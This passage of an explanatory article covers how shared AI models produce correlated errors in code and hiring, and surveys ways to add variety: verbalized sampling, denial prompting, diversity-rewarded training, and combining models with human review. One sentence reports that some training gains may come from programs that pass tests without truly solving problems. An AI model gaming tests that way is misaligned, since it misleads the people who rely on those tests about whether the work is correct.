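| This firm reads applications itself | 42% | 36% |
| This firm uses the software | 56% | 40% |

The software improves a firm's chances whatever the other firm does, so both firms adopt it. Each firm now has a 40% chance of hiring Ana, compared with 42% if neither had adopted it. Two independent readers both overlook her only 16% of the time, but when the shared software overlooks her, neither firm hires her. Kleinberg and Raghavan liken this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey slower.

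Their theorem has two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate in either ranking must be better, on average, than the second candidate in the same ranking. The firm that hires second must also do better when the first firm ranks less accurately. If both hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, although they would hire better people without it.

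The loss can be small, about 4% in one case with three candidates, and it disappears if the software is good enough. In the example, software that overlooked Ana less than 16% of the time would do better than the two readers.

Whether variety helps also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of falling for a charming but hopeless applicant. He gets a job 20% of the time if two evaluators share a ranking, but 36% of the time if they judge him independently, because either can make the mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan also found patterns of error for which sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps.

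Only one firm can hire Ana, but any number of clinics can use the best booking library, so the hiring result carries over to code only in part. It applies best where people compete or search, as when contestants look for a method that others have missed. It may also apply to new libraries. If no model suggests a good one, no clinic will try it, whereas a few of a thousand independent programmers probably would, and they could tell the rest.

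### Writing down the open choices

The easiest remedy is to spell out the open choices in the request. A clinic manager can ask the model to list the decisions her request left open. She can then correct the ones that don't suit her clinic and send the list back. Zhu and colleagues found that agents usually follow such rules.

This method takes a few minutes of the manager's time. The resulting programs will differ only where the clinics do, which is probably enough variety for a booking page. But a model may leave an assumption off the list because nothing in the request suggests that it is a choice.

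### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the user asks for several answers and a probability for each, for example with "Generate 5 responses with their corresponding probabilities". Zhang and colleagues reason that a request for one joke has a single most likely answer, and that raters' preference for familiar text has made that answer even more likely. The most likely response to a request for five jokes with probabilities is a set of different jokes.

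They compared several kinds of request, collecting 30 answers per topic for each. The table shows the average variety of meaning, out of a maximum of 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five answers | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, after step-by-step reasoning | 25.8 | 38.2 | 62.9 |

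Quality fell modestly on average. When models gave probabilities but no reasoning, the quality score fell from 59.3 to 56.5 for stories and by about one point for poems and jokes. The drop was larger for some models, such as GPT-4.1 mini, whose score for poems fell from 61.1 to 56.5. Zhang and colleagues also noticed that quality drops if the user asks for too many answers at once.

Much of the gain comes from asking for a list, with or without probabilities. On 40 questions with many right answers, such as "Name a US state", requests for one answer covered 10% of the right answers, lists covered 64%, and lists with probabilities covered 67%. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for probabilities did not reliably improve on a request for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it covered 92.8% of the possibilities without probabilities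 and 87.2% with them. A plain list is therefore the first thing to try. Probabilities do let the user ask for answers below a given probability, and lowering that limit made the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash more varied.

Variety in training data can also make the model trained on it more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 mathematics questions and trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on them. The small model scored 27.2% before this training and 26.1% after training on questions requested one at a time. It scored 30.5% with questions from lists and 32.7% with questions from verbalized sampling.

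For programs, the benefit depends on the model, since Jangra and Muresan saw a large gain with Gemma and a small one with Phi-4.

### Forbidding the usual method

A firmer approach is to forbid a technique the model has just used. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this denial prompting in *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*. The software asks a model to solve a problem and then, in a second request, to list the techniques in its solution, such as a loop or a function that calls itself. It picks one of these at random, adds a ban on it to the problem, and asks for a new solution. It repeats this up to five times.

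They tried it on 199 of the easiest Codeforces problems. The table shows the results for a version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

| Bans | Correct programs | Programs that obeyed every ban | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 100% | 16% |
| 1 | 12% | 75% | 8% |
| 2 | 7% | 46% | 4% |
| 3 | 5% | 33% | 2% |
| 4 | 2% | 26% | 0% |
| 5 | 2% | 14% | 0% |

The bans pushed GPT-4 towards unusual techniques. The share of its techniques that appeared in none of 30 human solutions rose from 4.5% without bans to 15.3% with five. But with five bans, no program was both correct and compliant with the bans.

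Current models probably lose much less accuracy, since Gemma lost hardly any when Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked it for a fundamentally different solution. Some of the bans were also unhelpful. A ban on loops, for example, makes an easy problem awkward without pointing to a better algorithm, so a programmer would do better to ban a whole algorithm or library. Each round takes at least one more request, and a second if a model has to identify the techniques.

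### Choosing models by their failures

Someone who wants several programs can also choose models whose failures overlap least. This involves running each model's program on the same set of inputs, with known answers, and counting the inputs on which each pair fails together. A fairly weak program can be a good partner for a strong one if it fails on different inputs. Choosing pairs this way helped in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, though their strongest model still did better alone.

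Testing takes the most effort, because shared failures between good programs are rare. If two programs fail together on four inputs in 10,000, a test with 1,000 inputs will probably show at most one such failure, which is too few to tell which pair of programs is better.

### Training against repetition

Developers can train the model itself to write more varied programs. Ordinary training with automatic rewards gives a program no credit for being different, so Le Bronnec and colleagues added a bonus for variety. For each problem, the model writes 32 programs, and JPlag, the plagiarism detector, measures how similar they are. Each program's bonus depends on how much the group's variety would change without it, so a program that differs from the others gains credit and a near copy loses it.

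The table compares ordinary training with training that includes the bonus. MBPP consists of short exercises, and TACO and Code-Contest of harder contest problems.

| Model and problems | Solved in one attempt, ordinary | With bonus | Solved within ten attempts, ordinary | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MBPP | 79.1% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, TACO | 29.2% | 30.3% | 48.2% | 55.5% |
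| Olmo 3 7B, MBPP | 64.8% | 71.6% | 84.1% | 95.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B, TACO | 26.3% | 26.0% | 45.5% | 46.5% |
| Olmo 3 7B, Code-Contest | 14.5% | 14.3% | 29.0% | 30.1% |

Varied attempts should help most when the model has ten tries, and they did for Qwen3-8B on TACO. The large single-attempt gains on MBPP are more surprising. Some of those gains may come from programs that pass the tests without fully solving the problem, a risk that Le Bronnec and colleagues acknowledge. The bonus made almost no difference for Olmo on the contest problems.

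Variety increased even among correct programs. For Qwen3-8B on MBPP, the effective number of structural groups among these programs rose from about 17 to 81. However, JPlag compares structure, so some of the different groups may use the same algorithm, arranged differently.

Raising the temperature instead added much less variety and lowered first-attempt success. Rewarding variety alone was worse, because the model soon stopped writing programs that worked. Another method, which rewards a program only when its group would have failed without it, also tended to increase variety, but it cut Qwen3-8B's first-attempt success on TACO from 29.2% to 15.8%.

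Together, the experiments on three small models took about 15,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. *PRISM* describes another training method that preserves variety in mathematics and code. Only the model's developer, not a clinic, can decide to use either method.

### What retraining cannot supply

Models trained on the same data may share its gaps, even if their answers vary widely. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) study this problem for software that learns to give yes-or-no answers, such as whether to approve a loan. They ask whether a developer with one set of examples can train several accurate models that rarely all fail on the same applicant.

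A model can give the wrong answer about an applicant because of its training examples or because of the random numbers used in training. Training more models with new random numbers helps if most random numbers lead to the right answer, but it probably won't help if the examples include nobody like her.

Their main theorem makes this precise. Let *q* be the chance that one trained model is wrong about a particular applicant, and assume that it is below one half. Let *ρ* limit how often the answer changes when the developer keeps the random numbers but draws a fresh collection of examples from the same population. Then, for at least a share 1 − √*ρ* of possible collections, the chance that *k* models trained on the same collection with independent random numbers are all wrong is at most

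(2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

If *q* is 10% and *ρ* is 1%, the limit is 0.3^*k*, or about 0.24% for five models, and it holds for at least 90% of collections. Five models trained on separate collections would have a lower joint error of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that some joint errors can't be reduced without more data. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a certain group and the dataset has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the dataset contains nobody from that group, in which case every model may reject the group's qualified members. Reducing that chance to 0.1% takes about seven times as much data.

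Training methods with a low *ρ* also need a lot of data. Cohen and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer with enough data should usually split it and train each model on its own share.

The proofs assume that the examples are a random sample, and the main ones also assume that every case has a fixed right answer. Neither assumption holds for a language model that learns from the web and writes whole programs, and Cohen and colleagues leave text generation to future work. The point about missing examples should still apply to such models. If the training text never shows a customer with only one name, training ten more models on it is unlikely to fix the sign-up form.

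### One strong model or three?

Suppose the clinic needs a function that finds a patient's record from the details on the booking page. It can use one program from a strong model or add programs from two weaker ones. The manager tests all three on 10,000 past bookings that staff have already checked. The strong program picks the wrong patient 10 times, and each of the others does so 50 times. The strong program fails together with each weaker one on four bookings, the two weaker ones fail together on 20, and all three fail together on three. (These figures are invented, and programs that fail together are assumed to pick the same wrong patient.)

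| Arrangement | Wrong patient, per 10,000 bookings | Bookings for staff to check |
|---|---|---|
| Strong program alone | 10 | 0 |
| Majority vote of all three | 22 | 0 |
| Strong program and one weaker one, with staff settling disagreements | 4 | 52 |

The vote is worse than the strong program alone because the two weaker programs can outvote it. If the three had failed independently, the vote would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 bookings.

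The best arrangement is to have staff check any booking on which the weaker program disagrees with the stronger one. At 200 bookings a day, they would check about one a day, and the number of wrong records would fall from one a week to two every five weeks. The extra checking is worthwhile when a mistake puts a child's appointment in her mother's record, but it would not be for the wording of a reminder, where the strong model alone is good enough.

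Before paying for a second model, the manager should add a line to the request saying that patients can share an email address. Without that line, both programs may pick the mother, in which case the alarm won't go off.
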